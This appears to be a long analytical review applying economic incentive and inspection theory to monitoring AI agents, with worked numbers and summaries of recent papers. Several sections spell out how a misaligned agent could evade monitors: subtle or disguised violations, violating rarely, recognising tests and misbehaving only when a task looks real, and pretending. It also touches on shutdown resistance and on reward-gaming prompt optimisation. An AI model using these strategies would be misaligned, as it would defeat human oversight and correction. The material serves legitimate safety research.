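It is also unclear why changing the rewards helped. By the end, the controller's estimates for the eight tables were within 0.02 of one another, and the default table that had failed as a fixed reward ranked third. The comparison does not include a run that switched tables at random, so the switching itself may have mattered more than the controller's choices. Agarwal and colleagues trained each version only once, and they acknowledge that coding gives unusually clean feedback. Because tests established whether the code was right, the experiment provides little evidence about auditors whose verdicts are as unreliable as those of the monitors described earlier.

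### Committing to a checking rate

If the overseer binds itself to check slightly more than 20% of answers, whatever it expects to find, the agent always does better by complying. Compliance then rises from 62% to 100% with almost no extra checking. If the catch reward of 1 represents the harm that a check prevents, the overseer's average loss from violations, checks and false alarms falls from 0.38 per answer to about 0.10.

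Commitment also removes the paradox of penalties. Doubling the spread lets a committed overseer check half as often and cuts its loss to 0.05, whereas without commitment the loss stays at 0.38. Game theorists call an inspector who commits first a leader, and Avenhaus and colleagues cover leadership.

The promise is hard to keep because, when the agent always complies, every check lowers the overseer's payoff by 0.5 and finds nothing, so the overseer is always tempted to skip the next one. Automation helps, since a program that selects answers at random will keep doing so even when the checks find nothing. Agarwal and colleagues propose such a scheme but did not test it. The auditor sends every answer it finds suspicious to a judge. The judge also receives a fixed share of the rest, chosen by a random draw that neither the agent nor the auditor can see.

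For example, suppose the random share is 5% and the judge is always right. If the auditor is as accurate as monitor A, 81% of violations reach the judge, and a spread of about 1.2 times the gain is enough to deter them. If the auditor never flags anything, 5% of violations still reach the judge, and a spread of 20 times the gain is enough. The random draw therefore sets a minimum share of violations that reach the judge, even if the auditor stays silent. It also exposes some of the auditor's misses, which the overseer can penalise.

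It does not ensure that a human judge looks carefully. Agarwal and colleagues mention a remedy from the economist David Rahman, who showed in 2012 that an overseer can keep a monitor honest by occasionally arranging violations for it to find. By the formula above, if the agent always complies and the rewards stay the same, 38% of answers would have to be planted violations before checking became worthwhile. If the reward for catching a violation were 10, about 5% would be enough. Other economists have shown that an overseer who can't commit may be able to delegate checking to a separately rewarded inspector, but the inspector and the agent might then collude.

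### Paying for a second check

An overseer who has a cheap signal can use it to decide when to pay for a better one. Suppose monitor B examines every action, an expert who is never wrong reviews its alarms, and the agent loses *L* only if the expert confirms a violation. With the expert, the largest gain that B deters rises from 0.40*L* to 0.50*L*, and a compliant agent no longer loses anything. The expert has to review 10% of harmless actions. Reviewing a random 10% of actions instead would deter only gains of up to 0.10*L*.

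But expert reviews can cost more than they are worth. In *Clause for Concern*, Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues study an overseer that buys work from an AI provider that might secretly use a cheaper model. The overseer gets a free first signal, such as whether the code compiles, and can pay for a second, such as an expert's review. In their starkest example, good work costs the provider 1 and is worth 2 to the overseer, bad work costs nothing and is worth nothing, and the first signal is uninformative. A review costs 1 and always reveals whether the work is good. To get good work, the overseer must pay 1 for the review and 1 to the provider, so it gains nothing. If no check were needed, the two sides would have a surplus of 1 to share.

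Checking at random lowers the cost of reviews, but there is no best contract, because the overseer can always save more by reviewing fewer jobs and paying more for each reviewed job that passes. Reviewing one job in ten and paying 10 for each pass cuts the average cost of reviews to 0.1, and reviewing one in a hundred and paying 100 would be cheaper still. The same problem arises with Becker's rare, extreme penalties.

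Garbuz and colleagues consider two realistic restrictions, either of which restores a best contract. One is that a review can never raise the provider's pay. The other is that the overseer can't commit to a checking rate, so it must have no reason to deviate from the rate it announces. The second restriction led to a 38% violation rate in the inspection game, but here the provider still does good work.

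The difference is that the contract can make unchecked work expensive. Suppose good work costs the provider 1 and a review costs 0.2. The overseer promises to pay 1 for work that passes a review and 1.2 for work it doesn't review. The overseer spends 1.2 either way, so skipping the review saves nothing, and the promise to check is believable even though the provider never cheats. This works because the payments cost the overseer money. A reward in training costs the overseer no money, so promising a high one for unchecked answers would give it no reason to check.

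Under these restrictions, random checking saves little. In an example with three possible levels of work, always reviewing after a promising first signal costs the overseer 6.6 per job. Random reviews reduce this to 6.375 if a review can't raise pay and to 6.315 if the overseer can't commit, savings of 3% to 4%. Computations by Garbuz and colleagues suggest that randomising doesn't help at all when the provider has only two options, but the researchers can't explain why.

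*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) uses published benchmark results to estimate the value of selective second checks. In one case, a provider answers questions with one of three OpenAI models. The overseer can see for free whether an answer is longer than 250 characters, and can pay for a human to compare it with a reference answer. Under the best contract, the overseer has only short answers reviewed and pays the provider $0.47 for each one the reviewer prefers to the reference. Long answers earn the provider $0.03 without review. Assuming a preferred answer is worth $2, the overseer gains $1.00 per question, 14% more than under the best alternative without selective checks.

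Under this contract, the overseer reviews promising work, because it uses the reviews to award a bonus. An overseer who uses a monitor to find violations reviews suspicious cases instead. The better choice can depend on the price of checking. In a second case, the provider fixes software bugs, and the overseer runs two tests and can then pay for eight more. When the extra tests are cheap, the overseer runs them under the best contract if both initial tests pass. As they get more expensive, the overseer runs them only if both fail, which is probably rarer with a good model, and eventually does not run them at all. These results are calculated from benchmark scores, and no provider actually chose a model in response to the contracts.

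## What happens to these limits when the agent adapts to the monitor?

In the inspection game, the agent chose whether to violate, but a check caught each violation with the same probability *t*. An agent that can also choose how or how often to violate influences the monitor's input, so *t* depends on both the agent and the monitor. Training can favour behaviour the monitor misses, so this can happen without deliberate planning by the agent.

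### Choosing among violations

Suppose an agent can commit three kinds of violation, and the developer's test set contains them in the proportions below. Monitor A still catches 80% of the violations in the test set overall and flags 1% of harmless actions. As before, *L* is the agent's loss from an alarm.

| Kind of violation | Share of test set | Detection rate | Gain to the agent | Largest gain A deters |
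|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagrant | 60% | 95% | 0.90*L* | 0.94*L* |
| Ordinary | 30% | 65% | 0.50*L* | 0.64*L* |
| Subtle | 10% | 35% | 0.40*L* | 0.34*L* |

An overseer who looked only at averages would expect the agent to comply, because the average gain is 0.73*L* and a detection rate of 80% deters gains of up to 0.79*L*. But a subtle violation is worth 0.40*L* − 0.35*L* = 0.05*L* on average, while compliance is worth −0.01*L*. Deterrence has to hold for each kind *i* separately:

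*gᵢ* ≤ (*tᵢ* − *f*)*L*

An agent that adapts to the monitor chooses the violation with the highest *gᵢ* − *tᵢL*, which in this example has the smallest gain. It then commits only subtle violations, so the monitor detects 35% of them.

The average is also a poor guide to improving the monitor. Catching every flagrant violation would raise A's average to 83% without deterring anything new. Raising the detection rate on subtle violations from 35% to 41% would add only 0.6 points to the average but would be just enough to make the agent comply. No penalty deters a kind of violation for which *t* is no higher than *f*, however good the average is.

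*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes the extreme case. The agent can comply, defect, or "pretend", which means doing whatever serves its own aims best without any risk of detection. Pretending serves those aims less well than defecting but better than complying, and the evaluator can't tell pretending from complying. A misaligned agent, whose aims conflict with the overseer's, therefore never complies.

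*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has a similar worst-case condition. It models a monitor that makes claims about an agent's deception and a verifier that scores those claims. A correct accusation earns the monitor *c*, a correct report of no deception earns zero, and any other report loses it *c*. The paper proves that, in equilibrium, the monitor reports truthfully and the agent doesn't deceive if two main conditions hold. The agent's penalty must outweigh the advantage of every deceptive policy, and the verifier's expected score must always be off by less than *c*/2. The right report can be worth only *c* more than a wrong one, so a verifier that underrates the first by *c*/2 and overrates the second by *c*/2 would erase the difference. A verifier that is off by only 0.1*c* on average therefore loses the guarantee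 if its error reaches 0.6*c* in a single kind of case.

### Training against alarms

Developers may use a monitor's alarms in training, for example by rewarding runs that raise none. Suppose a developer uses the earlier version of monitor A that never recognises 15% of violations and catches 94% of the rest. The agent takes one action per run and commits a violation in 10% of runs. In each round of training, the developer discards every run that raised an alarm and trains the agent to behave exactly as it did in the remaining runs.

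| Rounds of training | Runs that comply | Recognisable violations | Unrecognisable violations | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 8.5% | 1.5% | 80% |
| 1 | 97.8% | 0.56% | 1.6% | 24% |
| 2 | 98.3% | 0.03% | 1.7% | 2% |
| 100 | 95.6% | 0% | 4.4% | 0% |

Two rounds cut violations from 10% to 1.7% of runs. But the alarm rate falls from 8.9% to 1%, the same rate the overseer would see if the agent always complied, so it can no longer be used to measure the remaining violations. Unrecognisable violations then slowly become more common, because false alarms remove 1% of the compliant runs in every round but none of these violations. They would spread faster if they also earned more reward for the task.

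This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people use it as a target. Li and colleagues restate a formal version that Lang and colleagues proved in 2024. Let the evaluation error of a policy be its observed value minus its true value. If training picks policy Y over a truly better policy X, Y must have the higher observed value, so

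error(Y) − error(X) ≥ true value(X) − true value(Y)

For example, if policy X is worth 10 and policy Y is worth 7, Y can be chosen over X only if the evaluator overrates Y by at least 3 more than it overrates X. By the same inequality, if no two policies' errors differ by more than 1, picking the policy that looks best loses at most 1 in true value. But training searches through many policies for a high observed value, and some of those policies may score well only because the evaluator greatly overrates them.

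An agent can adapt to a monitor without knowing that the monitor exists. Kovařík and colleagues point to weeds that came to resemble crops because farmers pulled out the ones that looked different. They also cite an experiment with evolving computer programs, in which researchers checked certain episodes for programs that replicated too fast. The programs evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and fast in all the others. Kovařík and colleagues worry that penalising an AI system whenever a tool detects "deceptive thoughts" inside it might similarly produce a system that is deceptive and good at evading the tool.

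### Unmeasured tasks and costly disguise

Economists studied a related problem long before anyone trained language models. In Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and the employer can measure some of them better than others. Paying more for a measured task draws effort away from an unmeasured one if the two compete for the worker's effort. With one task of each kind, the best rate of pay for the measured task is

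(*b*₁ − *kb*₂) / (1 + risk term)

Here *b*₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, *b*₂ is the value of a little more effort on the unmeasured task, and *k* is how much unmeasured effort the worker gives up for each extra unit of measured effort. The risk term grows with the noise in the measurement and with the worker's dislike of risk.

For a monitor, the measured task is avoiding violations it recognises, and the unmeasured task is avoiding violations it doesn't recognise. Suppose that for every ten recognisable violations the penalty prevents, the agent commits four more unrecognisable ones, so *k* = 0.4. If an unrecognisable violation does twice as much harm as a recognisable one, the numerator falls from 1 to 0.2, and the best penalty is a fifth of what it would be without this displacement. If it does three times as much harm, the numerator is negative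 and any penalty for alarms increases the total harm from violations, however accurate the monitor is on the violations it recognises.

Holmstrom and Milgrom use this reasoning to explain why employers may pay fixed wages even when they have good, objective measures of output and workers respond strongly to incentives. This doesn't contradict Holmstrom's earlier result that extra information can help, since the employer can ignore a measurement. But a fixed wage makes sense only if the worker does a reasonable amount of both tasks without extra pay. An AI agent that learns to check what the user meant might commit fewer violations of both kinds, which would make *k* negative and the best penalty larger than usual.

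The other model, from Lacker and Weinberg's *Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification* (1989), concerns evidence that the agent can alter. A risk-averse person with an uncertain income shares the risk with a partner who is indifferent to risk. Everyone can see the income, but the person can falsify it at a cost. Under full insurance, the person would hand over an extra dollar for each extra dollar of income, and so would be strongly tempted to hide some. Lacker and Weinberg find that the best contract that gives no reason to falsify keeps the payment flat over the lowest incomes, then raises it by less than a dollar for each extra dollar shown. The best contract overall may tolerate some falsification.

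Something similar happens if an agent can pay a cost *d* to disguise a violation, which lowers the detection rate from *t* to *t*′. The agent will choose whichever version costs it less, so deterrence requires both

*g* ≤ (*t* − *f*)*L* and *g* ≤ *d* + (*t*′ − *f*)*L*

Suppose disguise cuts monitor A's detection rate from 80% to 10%. Raising the loss *L* works as before until *L* reaches 1.4*d*, where A deters gains of up to 1.1*d*. Above that point the agent would disguise any violation, so each further unit of loss raises the largest deterred gain by only 0.09 units instead of 0.79. Deterring a gain of 2*d* takes a loss of 11*d*, compared with 2.5*d* if disguise were impossible. If *t*′ is no higher than *f*, no loss, however large, deters a gain larger than *d*. Deterring such a gain then requires making disguise harder or using a monitor that detects disguised violations.

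### Rare violations

An agent can also make its violations harder to detect by committing them less often. If a share ε of its actions are violations and the overseer sees only the number of alarms, the alarm rate is *f* + ε(*t* − *f*). After *n* actions, the violations have added about *n*ε(*t* − *f*) alarms, while random variation in the number of false alarms is about √[*nf*(1 − *f*)]. The overseer can distinguish the added alarms from random variation only when the first number is well above the second, so the number of actions needed grows like 1/ε².

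The same result follows from the lower bound on detection time, ln(1/α)/KL, where α is the allowed chance of a false accusation. When ε is small, the evidence per observation is about ε²χ²/2, where χ² is the detectability measure used for long relationships, so

average number of observations ≥ about 2 ln(1/α) / (ε²χ²)

The second and third columns below give the exact bounds for monitor B (*t* = 50%, *f* = 10%) and α = 0.1%. The last three columns give averages for an overseer who investigates every alarm.

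| Share of actions that violate | Counting alarms: observations | Counting alarms: violations | Investigating: observations | Investigating: violations | Investigating: false alarms checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14 | 14 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 10% | 860 | 86 | 20 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 1% | 79,000 | 790 | 200 | 2 | 20 |
| 0.1% | 7.8 million | 7,800 | 2,000 | 2 | 200 |

An overseer who only counts alarms therefore suffers more violations before detection when the agent violates the rules less often. Better accuracy helps but doesn't change this pattern. With monitor A, the bound at ε = 0.1% is about 225,000 observations, including about 225 violations.

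Detecting violations by counting alarms is harder in practice because the overseer doesn't know *f* exactly. At ε = 0.1%, B's alarm rate is 10.04% instead of 10%, and no developer has measured a false alarm rate that precisely. Suppose auto mode's true rate is 0.4% and a cautious overseer assumes 0.5%, the highest rate consistent with Anthropic's test. If fewer than about 0.12% of the agent's actions are violations, its alarm rate stays below 0.5%, and the overseer can't detect them by counting alarms, however many actions it monitors.

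### Investigating each alarm

The most useful thing an alarm does is identify a particular action, and counting alarms discards that information. If the overseer investigates each alarm and establishes the truth, false alarms no longer hide the real ones. Each violation then leads to a confirmed catch with probability *t*, so the first catch takes 1/*t* violations on average, which is two for B and 1.25 for A, whatever the value of ε.

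The overseer has to investigate an average of (1 − ε)*f*/(ε*t*) false alarms before the first catch, a number that grows like 1/ε rather than 1/ε². When one action in 1,000 is a violation, this means clearing about 200 false alarms with B and 12 or 13 with A. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) studied contracts for this kind of situation, in which one party can learn the truth only by paying for it. As in the inspection game, an overseer who has cleared 150 false alarms in a row will be tempted to skip the next one.

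The calculation also assumes that investigators don't make mistakes. The auditors of AI research described earlier flagged 35% of honest assignments, so their confirmation would be weak evidence of a violation. But an imperfect investigation can still help a great deal. Suppose a reviewer confirms 90% of B's correct alarms and 1% of its false ones, with errors that are independent from case to case. Monitor and reviewer together then have a detection rate of 45% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%. If 1% of actions are violations and the overseer counts only confirmed alarms, the bound falls from 79,000 observations to about 1,400, which would include about 14 violations.

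Some problems remain even with perfect investigations. If the agent commits only violations that never set off an alarm, the overseer has nothing to investigate. Even after confirming a violation, the overseer may not know whether it was deliberate. Kovařík and colleagues note that an aligned AI system, one that shares the overseer's aims, will sometimes make mistakes, and that an evaluator may attribute harm caused by a misaligned system to something else. If the overseer needs to catch several violations before deciding whether to keep using the agent, the number committed before that decision rises in proportion to the number that must be caught.

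### How often would an agent violate?

Suppose again that the agent keeps whatever it gains until a test stops it, and that each violation is worth *g*. Its total gain against an overseer who only counts alarms is roughly ε*g* × 2 ln(1/α)/(ε²χ²), which grows without limit as the violation rate ε shrinks. An agent that didn't mind waiting would therefore violate as rarely as possible.

The sequential detection game in Harris and colleagues has a less extreme answer because compliance costs the agent something. The agent runs a policy of its choice in place of the reference policy that the overseer wants, and tries to collect the largest total reward before a sequential test stops it. The monitor chooses the test and tries to stop the agent as soon as possible for a given α. Since an efficient test takes about ln(1/α)/KL observations, the agent's expected total is

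ln(1/α) × average reward / KL

The agent therefore maximises reward per unit of KL, the average evidence against it from each output. A stricter α increases the agent's total reward but doesn't change the policy it chooses.

Harris and colleagues assume that the agent's average reward is negative when it complies by following the reference policy. Otherwise, it could comply forever and collect unlimited reward. When the test counts B's alarms, this assumption leads to a definite violation rate. If each action reduces the agent's reward by *m*, its average reward is ε*g* − *m*. Dividing this by ε²χ²/2 and maximising gives ε = 2*m*/*g*, twice the rate at which the agent breaks even. If *m* is 5% of *g*, the agent violates on about 10% of its actions and commits at least 86 violations on average before the test catches it.

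In the full game, the best policy multiplies the original model's probability of each output by *e*^(*r*/β), where *r* is the output's reward, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The number β is the highest reward per unit of KL that any policy can achieve. Harris and colleagues interpret it as the reward needed to make up for becoming more distinguishable by each extra unit of KL. A common way of training language models maximises reward minus β times the KL from the original model. A developer who uses this method with the same β gets, as a by-product, the policy that collects the most reward before detection.

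When every prompt is the same, the evidence from each output is *r*/β, so the monitor's best response is to add up the agent's rewards and accuse the agent when the total reaches β ln(1/α). The agent can't do better by switching policy, because whatever earns it reward also counts as evidence. Any policy with a positive average reward earns it roughly the same total before it is accused.

That result depends on what each side knows. The monitor knows the probability of every output under the reference policy, and in equilibrium it tests for exactly the policy that the agent is using. The agent knows which test it faces. An overseer of a coding agent has no such reference, since nobody can write down the probability of each command that a compliant agent might issue. The results also hold only approximately unless α is very small.

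Harris and colleagues relax one of these assumptions in an experiment. The agent represents a hosting company that charges by length, which gives it a reason to train its model to write longer responses. The auditor knows the original model and the company's incentive but doesn't have the altered model, so it trains its own version in the same way and uses that in its test. With Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, the auditor needed between 4.4 and 6.6 stories on average to detect the change, depending on the setting. A test using the company's actual model needed 1.7 to 2.5. A test that hedged across a range of candidate models needed 6.2 to 20.4 and wrongly flagged the honest model in 9% to 20% of trials, above the 5% limit. Knowing the incentive therefore helped a lot here, but the auditor also knew how the company had trained its model.

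### Tests that look like real work

An overseer can also test an agent before giving it real work. How much the overseer learns depends on whether the agent can tell a test from a real task. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant that faces 1,000 tests and, if deployed, 10,000 real uses. A misaligned assistant can write secure or vulnerable code each time, and the company deploys the assistant only if the company finds no vulnerable code in the tests.

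| Misaligned agent | Chance of passing all tests | Vulnerabilities in 10,000 uses if it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Violates in a fixed 1% of cases | 0.004% | 100 |
| Chooses its rate but can't recognise tests | 37% | 10 |
| Always recognises tests | 100% | 10,000 |

In the second row, the agent gains from each vulnerability and gets nothing from secure code or from being rejected. Its best violation rate is about one in 1,000. Suppose the company put the probability of misalignment at 50% before testing. After a clean set of tests, that probability falls to about 1 in 23,000 if the agent's behaviour is fixed, but only to 27% if the agent chose its violation rate. Running 10,000 tests instead would leave the chance of passing at 37%, but the agent would violate a tenth as often.

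Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, analyse the incentives in more detail. Their misaligned agent gains *R* from a bad action in deployment and loses 1 from a good action there, while rejection is worth zero. It has no memory of earlier tests and can't tell them from deployment, so it has to use the same probability *p* of good behaviour everywhere. If the overseer runs *N* tests and deploys only after a perfect record, the agent's expected payoff is

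*p*ᴺ × [*R* − (*R* + 1)*p*]

which is highest at *p* = [*N*/(*N* + 1)] × [*R*/(*R* + 1)]. With *R* = 9 and ten tests, the agent behaves well 82% of the time and passes with probability 13%. With 50 tests, *p* rises to 88%, but the chance of passing falls to 0.2%. Chen and colleagues call the first effect disciplining, because the misaligned agent behaves better once deployed, and the second screening, because the overseer rejects it more often. Screening becomes nearly perfect here, unlike in the coding example, because good behaviour in deployment costs this agent something. It will never behave well more than 90% of the time, so enough tests are almost certain to expose it.

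The overseer may prefer making a misaligned agent behave well to rejecting it. Suppose a good action helps the overseer as much as a bad one harms it. An agent that behaves well 90% of the time is then worth deploying even if it is misaligned. The overseer can get nearly this result by running many tests and setting the pass mark just under 90%, but only if it commits to that pass mark in advance. If it were free to decide afterwards, it would want to deploy the agent whatever its record, and the agent would have no reason to behave well. Screening out misaligned agents doesn't require commitment if the agent has no memory of earlier tests. If the agent does remember them, the overseer can keep it uncertain by randomising the number of tests, but without commitment these tests are no better than deciding without any.

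A misaligned agent usually benefits from being better able to tell whether it is being tested or deployed. Suppose each task contains a clue that correctly indicates "test" or "deployment" with some probability, independently across tasks. With *R* = 9 and 100 tests, the formulas of Chen and colleagues give the following results.

| Accuracy of the clues | Chance of passing 100 tests | Good behaviour once deployed |
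|---|---|---|
| No clues | 0.001% | 89% |
| 90% | 12% | 81% |
| 99% | 37% | 1% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% |

More tests can make up for noisy clues. With 1,000 tests and 99% accuracy, the chance of passing falls to 13% and good behaviour recovers to 80%. Chen and colleagues prove that screening becomes perfect as the number of tests grows, as long as every clue that appears in deployment also appears in tests with some minimum probability. The agent must then misbehave after at least one kind of clue, and with enough tests the overseer will see it do so.

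Screening can fail when some clues occur only in deployment. Suppose 15% of real tasks contain a clue that they are real, and the other 85% contain none. With *R* = 9 and enough tests, the agent's best strategy is to misbehave only when it is certain that the task is real. It then passes every test, however many it is given, and misbehaves in 15% of real tasks, gaining more than it loses. If fewer than 10% of real tasks contained such a clue, the agent would lose more than it gained from this strategy, and a large number of tests would screen the agent out.

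Better information for the agent can help the overseer. Chen and colleagues give an example in which more accurate clues that the agent gets in deployment raise the overseer's payoff when there are many tests. The clues make deployment more attractive to the misaligned agent, so it behaves better in order to be deployed. In their example, good and bad actions matter equally to the overseer, so even a misaligned agent can be worth deploying if it is disciplined enough. More accurate clues during tests have the opposite effect.

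These models assume that the overseer always knows whether the agent behaved well in a test, so they leave out the monitor's errors. Kovařík and colleagues warn against concluding from their coding example that enough tests can make the harm as small as one likes, because an agent that can pretend would still pass. False alarms are also a problem. If monitor A judged the tests, an agent that always complied would have only a 37% chance of completing 100 of them without an alarm. The overseer would have to investigate the alarms or tolerate a few, and tolerating them would give a misaligned agent more room to misbehave.

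## Do AI agents respond to incentives and monitoring as the models assume?

A penalty can deter an agent only if the agent's behaviour depends on the penalty. Economists can usually assume this of people, but researchers disagree about whether it is true of AI systems. Experiments on the question are recent, and their results are mixed.

### The dispute over principal-agent theory

The economist Robin Hanson had an early argument about this with Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue what people want). Christiano had described a future in which AI systems pursue measurable stand-ins for human goals and some of them seek influence. Hanson took this to mean that agency rents, the extra that overseers pay because agents' actions are hidden, would grow until people were worse off than without the agents. Economists' models of delegation typically produce modest rents,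 so he argued that anyone who expects AI to be radically different has to show why.

Christiano answered that he expected only ordinary rents. In his scenario, the main harm comes later, once these rents have given AI systems more influence over the future than people have. Principal-agent models calculate how much an agent can extract but not how it will use those gains, so they provide no evidence for or against this scenario.

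Critics also doubt that the models fit AI at all. Most of the models assume that the overseer knows every action open to the agent, is at least as capable as the agent, and can enforce the agreed payments and penalties. But an overseer who has never thought of a particular violation can't set a penalty for it or test a monitor on it. Hanson thinks this kind of criticism is too easy to make, because every theory makes simplifying assumptions and human principals are often unaware of what their agents could do. This is a fair defence of the method, but it gives less support to any particular number the models produce, because results in this field can reverse when a detail changes, as they did for linear and two-level pay.

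The debate also raised the question of why imperfect monitoring should produce any rent, since in some textbook models the overseer makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer and the agent gets nothing extra. The bonus calculation given earlier suggests that the rent arises because an agent offered less than the smallest sufficient bonus would have no reason to comply once hired. The overseer should therefore refuse a rival agent's offer to work for less. Competition between agents can remove the rent only if they can pay up front for the job, and it is unclear what an AI agent would pay with.

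In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Kolt (2026) gives reasons to doubt that AI agents respond to incentives and monitoring as the models assume. Pay, fines and disgrace influence people because people care about money, freedom and reputation, which AI agents don't value by default. A developer could train an agent to care about its own resources, but this would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to solve. AI agents are also harder to monitor because they act at great speed and scale, and some of their tasks, such as running an online shop, are difficult to evaluate. AI monitors can keep up, but they can fail in the same ways as the agents they monitor.

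Kolt also lists some advantages that AI agents have over human agents. A program can record everything it does, and developers can read its intermediate reasoning and run experiments that would be impossible with people. An overseer can therefore run the same agent thousands of times with and without a penalty to measure whether the penalty changes its behaviour.

### What could count as a gain or a loss

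Agarwal and colleagues say that an agent has an incentive to do something only when the training signal makes that behaviour more likely. This definition avoids the question of what a program cares about. They also define a penalty as an update to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The gain *g* is then the extra training reward from a violation, such as finishing a task through a forbidden shortcut, and the loss *L* is the reward the developer deducts after an alarm.

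This reading leads to the same condition for deterrence as before. Let *p* be the agent's current probability of violating, and suppose each round of training shifts the log-odds of a violation in whichever direction raises the average reward. For a standard training method, the shift is proportional to

*p*(1 − *p*) × [*g* − (*t* − *f*)*L*]

When *g* is less than (*t* − *f*)*L*, the bracket is negative and training makes violations rarer, even if the agent never reasons about penalties. However, the shift is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 2,500 times smaller for an agent that violates once in 10,000 actions than for one that violates half the time. A large penalty can therefore quickly remove a violation that is common in training but has almost no effect on one that is rare there.

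A model's weights usually stay fixed after release, so an alarm has to have some consequence other than retraining. The overseer can block a command, withdraw permissions, end the session or shut the agent down. These measures affect the agent's choices only if it reasons about them or if its training included similar situations. A model that keeps no memory between sessions can't learn from an earlier suspension, so the overseer has to tell it about the penalty in each session. It is also unclear what discount factor such a model has, or whether it has one.

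The threat of shutdown, which looks like the largest possible loss, deters only an agent that puts some value on continuing to run. Kolt warns that such an agent has a reason to resist being switched off. A larger *L* would then also increase the agent's gain from one violation, disabling the monitor.

The theory fits much better when the "agent" is the company that supplies the AI. The provider in the contracts of Garbuz and colleagues is a company that wants money and can respond to payments.

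### A game with stated payoffs

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tested the response to incentives most directly, using a text game about hidden effort in a team. Two agents each pick an option in their own case, and one of the options is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which one, by paying a fee *k* and giving up a chance to earn 0.35 on its own task. It can then post a warning. The team reward depends on both agents picking correctly.

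In the most controlled version, Malenfant scripted the partner's behaviour so that the team succeeded if the agent looked up the unsafe option and failed if it didn't. Team success was worth 1 in total, and the agent's share of this was α. Looking therefore brought the agent α and cost it *k* + 0.35, so a self-interested agent should look only if

α > 0.35 + *k*

He gave five models 3,015 decisions each, with nine different fees. The middle columns of the table show how often each model looked when looking brought a net loss of 0.05, no net gain or loss, or a net gain of 0.05. The last column compares the share at which the model began to look more than half the time with the share the formula predicts.

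| Model | Small loss | Break-even | Small gain | Average error in switching point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 69% | 100% | 0.013 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 3% | nearly 100% | 0.024 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15% | 100% | 100% | 0.030 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | over 50% | over 50% | over 50% | no switching point |
| Fable 5 | over 50% | over 50% | over 50% | no switching point |

Sol and Nemotron behaved almost exactly as the formula predicts. Poor arithmetic doesn't explain why the others departed from it, since all five models identified the better-paid action at least 99.7% of the time. Fable looked in 97.9% of the cases where doing so cost it money, and Opus in 46.3%. In their written reasons, they sometimes acknowledged the loss and put the partner's safety first. Opus looked in only 15% of the cases with a small loss, so it must have looked more often, on average, when the loss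 was larger. Self-interest doesn't predict that pattern, and the small error in Opus's switching point doesn't reveal it.

These departures helped the team, so an overseer would welcome them. But they also mean that payments and penalties would have had little influence on Fable in this version of the game. Moving from low to high shares raised its rate of looking by only 4.7 percentage points.

The models behaved differently when Malenfant let them play the whole game without a script. Fable, which had been nearly indifferent to payoffs in the scripted version, became very sensitive to them, looking in 56% of cases when there was no fee and never at a fee of 0.40. Muse's rate of looking fell from 77% to 3% over the same range of fees. But Muse never earned the alternative reward, and the share of its answers in a valid format fell from 72% to 3%, so much of the drop was a failure to play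 the game properly rather than a response to incentives.

Malenfant also ran the full game on fourteen open-weight models. Several failed because they broke the required format or didn't pass on what they had found. Gemma-2-2B, for example, looked 78% of the time but passed on the information only 9% of the time. The close match with theory comes from three of the five models in the scripted test, which included only one of these fourteen, Nemotron.

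Optimisation had a stronger effect than stated payoffs. When an automatic method rewrote Muse's instructions to raise its score, team success rose from 22% to 100%, but looking fell from 51% to 0.3%. The new instructions earned the reward without the effort that the game was designed to measure. They relied on a pattern in which the option with the highest visible value was always the unsafe one. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed the pattern and to zero when he reversed it.

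This game has no monitor, and so no detection rate or false alarm rate. It also gave the models their payoffs in plain text, and following a stated payoff may be closer to following an instruction than to being motivated by a reward. *Law in Silico* (2025), which used language models to simulate people deciding whether to commit crimes, shows why this distinction matters. Simulated crime rose sharply when the prompt said that offenders rarely got into trouble, and fell to zero in all three scenarios when it said that serious consequences were likely. The models had presumably learned from human writing that punishment deters people, and could reproduce that pattern without being deterred themselves.

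An agent may also want to exploit a monitor but do it badly. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) studied AI merchants on a simulated marketplace, where a penalty applied only once complaints exceeded the expected rate of false ones by some margin. If each lie draws a complaint with probability *t* and each honest claim with probability *f*, a perfect exploiter can lie in a share of cases equal to

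margin × *f*/(*t* − *f*)

without paying anything. With B's rates and a margin of 50%, that share is 12.5%. But language models told to exploit the tolerance overshot badly, fabricating roughly half to three-quarters of the time, and lost their reputations. A penalty rule designed to withstand a perfect exploiter may therefore be stricter than present models require, though that could change as they improve.

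### Telling a model that someone is watching

Models seem to write differently when told they are being monitored. In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) ran 100 debates between copies of GPT-5.2 about whether AI is conscious. They varied what the agents heard about observers and measured how much the variety of their vocabulary grew over ten rounds. It grew by 24% to 25% when the agents heard that people were monitoring and evaluating them, 22% when the observer was an automated auditor, and 18% when there was only a passive audience. The evidence for an overall effect was only moderate (*p* = 0.031), and vocabulary growth does not measure whether agents commit violations.

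*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) tested whether models are more honest about their reasoning when told that someone is observing it, and found no clear effect. It inserted hints into questions and checked whether the models mentioned them in their reasoning. They did so in 20.7% of trials when not told about an observer and in 21.8% when told. With about 1,900 trials in each condition, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of 1.5 percentage points to a rise of 3.7.

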